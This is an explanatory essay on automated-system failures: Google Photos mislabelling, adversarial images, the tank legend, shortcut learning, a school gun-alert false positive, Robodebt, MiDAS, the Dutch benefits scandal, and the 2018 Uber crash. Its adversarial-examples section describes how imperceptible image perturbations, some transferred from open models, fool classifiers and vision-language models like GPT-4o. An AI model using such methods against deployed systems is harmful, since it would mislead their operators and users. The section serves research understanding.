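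Zunger gave a more technical explanation at the time. According to NDTV, he said that obscured faces can cause errors and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. This is compatible with the employees' account, because a more varied collection of images would probably have exposed a weakness in the processing.

Neither explanation is complete. Zunger also said that the app had labelled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). Confusing people with animals was therefore a general fault, and a shortage of photographs of Black people could at most explain why they received the especially cruel gorilla label. The dog labels caused no comparable scandal, although standard training would have penalised both errors equally.

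A program that took the difference into account would need a separate threshold for each label. Suppose a correct label is worth *B* to the user, a wrong one does harm *C*, and the label is correct with probability *p*. Showing it is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a wrong "dog" label does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, the app should show the label only when the classifier is more than 83% confident. If a wrong "gorilla" label does 10,000 times as much harm, the threshold rises to 99.99%, and few classifiers' confidence scores are reliable at that level. By this calculation, removing the label is close to the best choice. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported the removal on similar grounds, since people rarely need to label a gorilla.

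The former employees said another reason was that too few staff had tried the feature before its release. A later case at Google supports them. A person who worked there told the newspaper that, years afterwards, the company's Nest security camera also mistook some Black people for animals. Internal testing revealed the fault, and Google fixed it before customers had the feature. The training data may well explain the 2015 error, but a modest test on photographs of varied people could have caught it before release.

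### Images made to fool a classifier

By 2015 researchers already knew that a classifier could be confidently wrong, because they had learned to make it so on purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choice. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the problem for an image *x* and a wrong label *l* was to

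minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1,

where *f* is the classifier and *r* the change. An exact solution is usually out of reach, so they used an optimisation program that balanced the size of the change against the network's error on the label *l*.

Researchers altered randomly chosen photographs to make AlexNet, then a leading network, label them "ostrich", and they always succeeded. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 for each colour, and people could hardly see any difference.

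The experiments on handwritten digits show how special these changes were. The table gives results for a network that misread only 1.54% of ordinary test digits.

| Change to the digits | Average distortion | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for this network | 0.065 | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 4.3% |
| Designed for a smaller network of the same type | 0.058 | 6.6% |
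| Designed for a much simpler classifier | 0.14 | 47% |

Random noise more than four times as strong had almost no effect. The last two rows matter for security because an attacker could prepare images on one network and use them against another. Szegedy and colleagues say that a "relatively large fraction" of the images also fooled a second network, but it ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

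Why should such small changes work? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that the main cause is that networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Take a score that adds up 150,528 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Now move every pixel by one step out of 255, always in the direction that raises the score. The total change is

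150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the directions of the pixel changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the typical effect on the score is only about √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015. In the softmax formula, raising one score by 5.9 multiplies that label's odds by about 365. Real networks are not simple sums, but the argument led to a fast method that needs only one calculation of how each pixel affects the error. In the paper's best-known example, the network labeled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence before the change and a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after it.

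*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes how Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune fooled an image classifier without starting from real photographs. They generated abstract patterns, kept those that scored highest for some label, altered them at random and repeated the process. After 5,000 rounds, the network's median confidence was about 88% for images in which people saw only stripes, grids and blobs. When the researchers retrained the network with an extra category for such patterns, new patterns reached a median of only about 12%. The same remedy failed on a network for handwritten digits, so adding a category does not work for every network.

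Slightly altered images can also mislead models much newer than AlexNet. Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that such images misled GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI models that can describe pictures in words, more than 90% of the time. They prepared the images using freely available models, without access to the inner workings of OpenAI's. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the figure may not hold for them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that most networks of AlexNet's type are vulnerable to small changes in their input.

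The experiments are relevant to Google Photos because they show that a high score can be poor evidence of what is in a picture. Nobody attacked Google Photos, though, and an ordinary snapshot is very unlikely to contain a carefully calculated change.

### The tank story

A more famous example of a network learning the wrong feature probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network on photographs of woods with and without camouflaged tanks. It performed perfectly on held-back photographs from the same set, then did no better than chance on a new set from the Pentagon. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the original tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

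*The Future of Neural Networks* (2012) presents as fact the story of a neural network that was trained to spot tanks in photographs but learned an irrelevant clue instead. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker use the story as an example of a system that learns the wrong function. The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for an original source and found none. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of retellings, which disagree about the decade, the nationality of the tanks and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The earliest printed version in the collection is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year.

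In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, at the company Philco-Ford, built a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. Their group's preliminary work removed absolute brightness from the images, which would have made the supposed mistake of sorting them by brightness difficult. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to make the results secret. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote in 2013 that he had once suggested after a talk on tank detection that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones.

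Branwen thinks Fredkin's question turned into an answer as people repeated it. That is a reasonable guess, although nothing proves Fredkin was commenting on Kanal's project. A similar failure could be recorded in a classified file. But in more than thirty years of retelling in print, no one has named a researcher, report or date, which is strong evidence against such a failure.

Image classifiers can learn a coincidental pattern in their training pictures instead of the intended one, a fault researchers call *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved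 the shapes, it classified them by position. Shape and position predicted the training labels equally well, so the network had no basis for preferring shape. Testing it on pictures held back from the training set would not have exposed the problem, because those pictures had the same arrangement.

A network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background is another standard example that is real but often misreported. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately built the bad classifier in 2016 to see whether people would notice. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted it at first, and only 3 still did after seeing which parts of each picture had determined the label.

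Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found an accidental case, which is better evidence that the problem arises in practice. A classifier of an older type than neural networks recognised horses in a widely used set of photographs partly by a copyright mark on many of the horse pictures. A neural network tested on the same photographs relied on the horses themselves.

Researchers can look for shortcuts by covering parts of an image and seeing whether the label changes. Henderson and Rothe (2017) presented a tool for this in *Picasso* and tried it on a photograph of a tank. The network still classified the image as a tank when they covered parts of the sky, but not when they covered the treads.

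### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

A false label brought armed police to a school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools began using a system from the security company Omnilert in 2023 and eventually connected it to more than 7,000 existing cameras. Its machine-learning model searches the footage for objects that look like firearms. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's own staff review any detection that passes a set threshold and can forward it to the school system. School safety officials then validate or cancel the alert, and only validated alerts are supposed to reach the police.

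On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. The software flagged an object in his hand, and an Omnilert reviewer forwarded the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the events that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
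| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found a crisp packet in his pocket.

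The school system's review had therefore worked, cancelling the alert within two minutes, but the principal did not know about the cancellation. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner reported its findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged a still image. The cancellation came as another text, which a person studying a picture on a phone could easily overlook. Principals received alerts only for their information and were supposed to take any concerns to the central security office. The investigators could not confirm that the principal or anyone else had attended training on this procedure, because the school system had no attendance records. The alert went to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department.

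The superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had worked as designed. These statements can both be true if the design allows for false alarms and relies on people to remove them. Even so, the classifier made an error, and the first human reviewer failed to catch it.

#### What the software reacted to

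A company spokesman told The Banner that lighting and other problems with the image had made the packet look like a gun. Allen, who saw the image, thought it looked like a bag of crisps. The inspector general attributed the alert mainly to the position and angle of his hand, with a small object sticking out past the fingers. If so, the system may have relied on a shortcut like the ones described above, since many people in pictures of guns hold their hands that way. Omnilert has not released the image, so this is speculation.

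Allen's grandfather asked whether the software had flagged Allen because he is Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race. That reasoning is weak, because Google Photos was not given anyone's race either, and its errors still affected racial groups unequally. Settling the question would require comparing false-alarm rates for students with different skin tones, in the same lighting and with the same objects.

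Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. The complaint alleges that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun, and that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false. Matthews points out that the inspector general's figures were more specific. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts sent on to the schools required a police call. Together, these figures mean that fewer than about 1 in 2,500 of the original detections required a police call. Some of the rest were not plain mistakes, because they involved replica guns or objects worth a closer look.

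A score of 90% is compatible with figures like these. Suppose half the images used to train a classifier contain guns, and the classifier gives a new image a score of 90%. The odds that the image shows a gun are nine to one only if guns are as common where the 
classifier is used as they were in training. If one in a million of the hand-held objects that a school camera records is a gun, the odds fall to about nine in a million. Omnilert's training data are not public, so this example cannot give the actual odds for its system. It shows only why such a score should not be read as the chance that a student is armed.

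A higher threshold would mean more misses, and Omnilert already faces a lawsuit over an alleged one. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, and then himself. According to a complaint that an injured student filed in May 2026, the system was running and did not detect the handgun before the first shot. Omnilert's critics in Maryland want fewer false alarms and those in Tennessee want fewer misses, so the company can satisfy both only by making the classifier more accurate or the cameras' view clearer.

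Baltimore County kept the system and retrained its administrators in November 2025. On 7 November, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, another alert sent police to search Parkville High School, where they found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people should receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. *Omnilert*, by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes a more direct fix, in which the police dispatch system would record cancellations automatically and dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone. At Kenwood, that check would have shown that officials had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it.

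## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The system was rule-based, unlike the image classifiers that mislabelled people. Its software had some bugs, but most of the harm came from a rule that worked as officials had intended.

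The Department of Human Services ran the scheme through Centrelink, which pays Australian benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, provides the fullest account. Much of this section draws on the commission's overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces.

### How averaging created debts

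Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when income is low. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, while the tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid them over a longer period. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt compared the two records. A computer spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and looked for fortnights in which this average was higher than the reported earnings. The department then asked the person to explain the difference and demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

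Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings in those months. To simplify the real rules, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
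| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$500 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |
| False overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty would raise it to A$6,435.

An honest answer might not have helped her, because the department asked people to confirm their employer's name and total earnings, and A$26,000 was the right total. The Commission found that many people confirmed such figures without any warning that the system would then average the earnings and bill them for the resulting debt.

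The system often used the employment dates that the employer supplied. With the right dates, it would have divided the A$26,000 by 13 and found no debt. But employers could report the whole financial year, and even exact dates do not account for irregular work. Under the simplified rules, a man who receives benefits all year and earns A$2,000 and nothing in alternate fortnights should get A$500 every four weeks, but averaging would allow him only A$100. If he earned A$400 and A$800 instead, both methods would give A$500. Averaging does no harm when earnings are steady or vary within a limited range, but many people on benefits have casual jobs with large gaps between shifts.

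### From a bad estimate to a demand for money

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, made employers provide detailed payment records. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

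Robodebt began with 866,857 mismatches from three tax years. In September 2016 it moved to a national online system, which sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files officers had previously reviewed in a year. Most of the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. It had not properly evaluated its 2015 pilots. The new software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted one job twice because the employer's name appeared in two versions.

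The department also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to show what they had earned as much as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some of their employers had gone out of business. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the pilots only about 40% of people made contact. When people did not respond, the system applied the average. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

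These two decisions turned a poor estimate into a debt. A third, to carry on despite repeated warnings, kept the scheme going for years.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, doubted that averaging fitted the law | Human Services continued to develop the scheme |
| February 2015 | A briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary |
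| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists and welfare groups reported false debts | The department paused the online system, then resumed it |
| By May 2017 | About 29 tribunal decisions had rejected averaging as proof of a debt | The department dealt with the individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the draft completed and did not act on it |
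| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for the debt in a test case | The department recalculated that debt to zero and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on them alone in November |

The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so people who received a demand could not easily learn that others had already won.

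The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, should have been a stronger safeguard. Officials gave him legal advice from 2017 that supported averaging "as a last resort", but at first withheld the advice from 2014. When he asked for earlier advice, they supplied it but falsely said that the scheme had since changed. In April 2017 he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then cited his report to answer their critics.

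### The government's reasons

The government wanted to save money, and it expected A$1.7 billion in savings over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt, mostly through the income checks. According to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023), the stated purpose was to "detect, investigate and deter suspected welfare fraud and non-compliance". Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". After the first wave of complaints, ministers argued that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the method had not changed. Officials added that they used averages only when people had failed to provide better information.

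An agency does need some way to check earnings, because people with irregular jobs misreport them, often by accident. But a missing payslip is not evidence of what someone earned, and the claim that nothing had changed was untrue. The savings forecast was also weak, because officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, and the Commission thought that these had probably yielded most of the money. Commissioner Catherine Holmes described fraud as minuscule in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

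### What the courts and inquiries found

On 27 November 2019 the government conceded in a test case, *Amato*, that an averaged debt was invalid. The declarations in *Prygodicz*, a class action, extended this to members' debts that the government had based on averaged tax data without other evidence, such as proof of a steady income.

Some people with invalid debts had been overpaid, and the government could have claimed the money lawfully if it had gathered proper evidence. The court did not have to decide how many of the debts calculated by averaging income were wrong, so the total of A$1.763 billion is the amount claimed unlawfully, not the amount miscalculated.

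The average claim was about A$4,070. The government collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,970 each. In 2020 it promised to refund this money and cancel the unpaid debts. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later put the number of people affected at 526,000. He also quoted the Commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million to run and wind up and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

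The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and it knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a letter in 2017. In objections to the class-action settlement, people described financial hardship, suicidal thoughts and the shame of being treated as welfare cheats. The Commission also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

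The investigations reached different conclusions about what officials knew. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. Two years later, after receiving more than 958,000 government documents, Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. Her finding deserves more weight because she had much more evidence.

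In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, two of the six people Holmes had referred to it, had engaged in corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, whom Holmes had criticised for failing to make sure that Cabinet was properly informed. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions would not have been admissible in a criminal trial.

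### Compensation and changes to the rules

Murphy approved the class action's first settlement, of A$112 million, in 2021. The government was already refunding the debts, so this money mainly represented interest. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, it averaged about A$260 for each of the roughly 394,000 people entitled to a share. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* reports that more than half received less than A$300 and a quarter less than A$50.

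Evidence from the Royal Commission gave the lawyers grounds to appeal, which they did in September 2024. A year later, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* announced a further A$475 million in compensation, an average of A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In September 2026 Parliament passed the bill described in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), which protects the payments from welfare income tests that could otherwise have reduced claimants' benefits.

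The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. It urged the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also said agencies using such systems should explain them in plain language, offer a clear way to challenge decisions and publish the systems' rules for experts to examine. Publishing the rules would have been especially useful for Robodebt, since anyone who knew how casual work is paid could have spotted the flaw. But some officials already knew about the legal problem, so the recommendation to attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals may matter more. The government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, but not the one that would have made Cabinet documents easier for the public to obtain.

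### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state's unemployment agency was deep in debt after the recession, and auditors thought it had been overlooking overpayments. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a US$47 million rule-based system that could find claimants guilty of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. According to claimants who later sued, MiDAS spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's. It also often lacked relevant records because of a fault in importing data, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state checked some of these and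 found 93% to be wrong. A larger review in 2017 overturned 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff were involved. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the second figure shows that many findings were wrong even when staff were involved.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did involve a learned model. From 2013 the tax authority used it to score applications for risk of inaccuracy, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticises the use of nationality in the model, which gave applicants without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, many of them on low incomes or from ethnic minorities, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was not the only cause. Chermaine Leysner, a mother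 whose case appears in Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), received her repayment demand in 2012, before the model was in use. Officials also interpreted the law so strictly that a family could lose its whole allowance for the year over a small paperwork mistake. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families staff examined, but those families would still have faced the same penalties.

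## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

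The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The software combined learned object recognition with hand-written rules, and the worst faults were in the rules. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

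### How the software predicted an object's path

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software handled each detected object in four steps:

1. It tracked the object's position and calculated its speed and direction.
2. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.
3. It gave most objects a likely goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane.
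4. It predicted a path from the goal and the object's earlier positions, which the NTSB calls its tracking history.

If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the car slowed down or steered around the object.

The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other." It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, because Uber had not accounted for people crossing elsewhere. The software could still predict such a pedestrian's path from her movements, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

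Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history. It was left with a single position, from which it could not determine the object's direction or speed. The table summarizes the NTSB's record of the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
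| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
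| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right throughout, but the software never predicted that she would continue. When it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up some tracking history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. Most times it changed her classification, it treated her as a new, stationary object. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

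A very simple prediction would have done better. According to the NTSB's measurements, Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median strip at 5.6 seconds. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, about 20 feet from the strip. If she continued at the same speed, her distance from the strip at the moment of impact would be

20 + (20 − 10) / (5.6 − 3.9) × 3.9 ≈ 43 feet.

The car's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet. These rough measurements suggest that the software could have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead, without recognising the object as a pedestrian, just by keeping its earlier positions when the label changed.

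It is less clear why the software never classified the victim as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crossing. The NTSB says something similar in one passage, but elsewhere it says that the software could identify pedestrians away from crossings and did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. The second version is more plausible, because the software had a rule for predicting the paths of such pedestrians.

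### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. Because of the limit on how fast braking could increase, the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the permitted maximum.

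In an emergency, the software held back all braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second it checked the hazard again and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. This was a legitimate worry, since a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these.

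After the second had passed, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent a crash. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Together, these rules meant that the check after the delay was bound to fail for any real obstacle that stayed in the way. An emergency by definition already required more braking than the limits allowed, and at 43 mph the one-second delay brought the car about 60 feet closer. The car could brake hard after the delay only if the obstacle moved or the software changed its prediction.

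In Herzberg's case the delay lasted until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the alert sounded. The NTSB found that the software did not alert the operator when the delay began, although *IEEE Spectrum* reports that it did. Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

#### How much earlier braking would have helped

Suppose the car had started to brake at 1.2 seconds, when its speed was 43.2 mph, or 19.31 metres per second. The recorded speeds put it about 22.26 metres, or 73 feet, from the point of impact. With constant braking at 7 m/s², it would have reached that point at

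√(19.31² − 2 × 7 × 22.26) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17.5 mph.

The limit on how quickly braking can build up makes a large difference. After *t* seconds, the car is braking at only 5*t* m/s², so its speed is 19.31 − 2.5*t*² m/s and it has travelled 19.31*t* − (5/6)*t*³ metres. It covers 22.26 metres in about 1.23 seconds, by which time it has slowed only to 15.5 m/s, or 34.7 mph.

The next table adds two cases, one in which braking builds up at the faster rate Uber allowed after the crash, and one with the hardest braking police thought the car could do on that road. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed.

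| Braking from 1.2 seconds | Speed at impact | Energy relative to the actual crash |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the actual slowing | 39 mph | 100% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 34.7 mph | 79% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 23.3 mph | 36% |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 17.5 mph | 20% |
| 9 m/s² immediately | Stops about 5 feet short | None |

These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly and that the collision happens at the same place. In the last row, a delay of 0.2 seconds would turn the near miss into a collision at about 14 mph. The 34.7 mph figure also does not account for the car's gentle slowing for a right turn, which would reduce it to about 31 mph. Braking would also have made the car arrive later. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have given Herzberg another 0.4 seconds, enough to walk about two feet and perhaps turn a direct hit into a glancing one.

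Removing the one-second delay would have cut the impact speed by only about 4 to 8 mph if the limit on how quickly braking could build up had stayed in place. The car needed to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop within its braking limits. By then it had been detecting Herzberg for 3.4 seconds, so the loss of her tracking history probably did more harm than the suppressed braking.

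### The disabled Volvo brakes

The XC90 came with City Safety, Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the braking system had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations, changing Herzberg's speed and angle. Its City Safety system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

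Volvo had an interest in a good result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The results are also hard to reconcile with the limits the NTSB lists for City Safety, whose pedestrian braking worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce the speed by at most 28 mph. The car was travelling at about 43.5 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provides better evidence. On a closed course, it drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

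The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a safeguard without fully replacing it. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had resolved the technical obstacles by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority.

### One operator and a television show

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person might have spotted a hazard or objected to a colleague using a phone. After the change, the only person watching the road occasionally had to look away to use the tablet.

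Vasquez had completed the 11.2-mile test route 73 times with the software driving. Footage from inside the car shows that on her last trip she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. According to a streaming service's records, her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

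She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Her lawyers later said instead that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee (Newsday, 2023). The difference affects how much blame Uber deserves, but on either account she was not watching the road.

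#### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

The NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Four days after the crash, police ran a visibility test in which an officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle at the edge of the road. The test driver could see her from 637 feet away, but seeing her was easier than seeing the pedestrian would have been for the Uber operator, because the test driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

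The NTSB estimated that Herzberg would have been in an attentive driver's normal view from 3.9 seconds before impact, and that the driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The estimate allows for the bend before the crash site, where drivers tend to look along the curve. The 1.9-second figure seems cautious. The NTSB apparently subtracted the car's stopping time from the time left before impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one moving at constant speed. Comparing distances gives the driver about 2.6 seconds.

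Unlike an ordinary driver, an operator also has to decide whether the car is about to brake by itself. Nothing on Uber's tablet would have shown her that the software had failed to predict Herzberg's path, and waiting to see whether the car braked would have used up some of those 2.6 seconds.

#### Automation complacency

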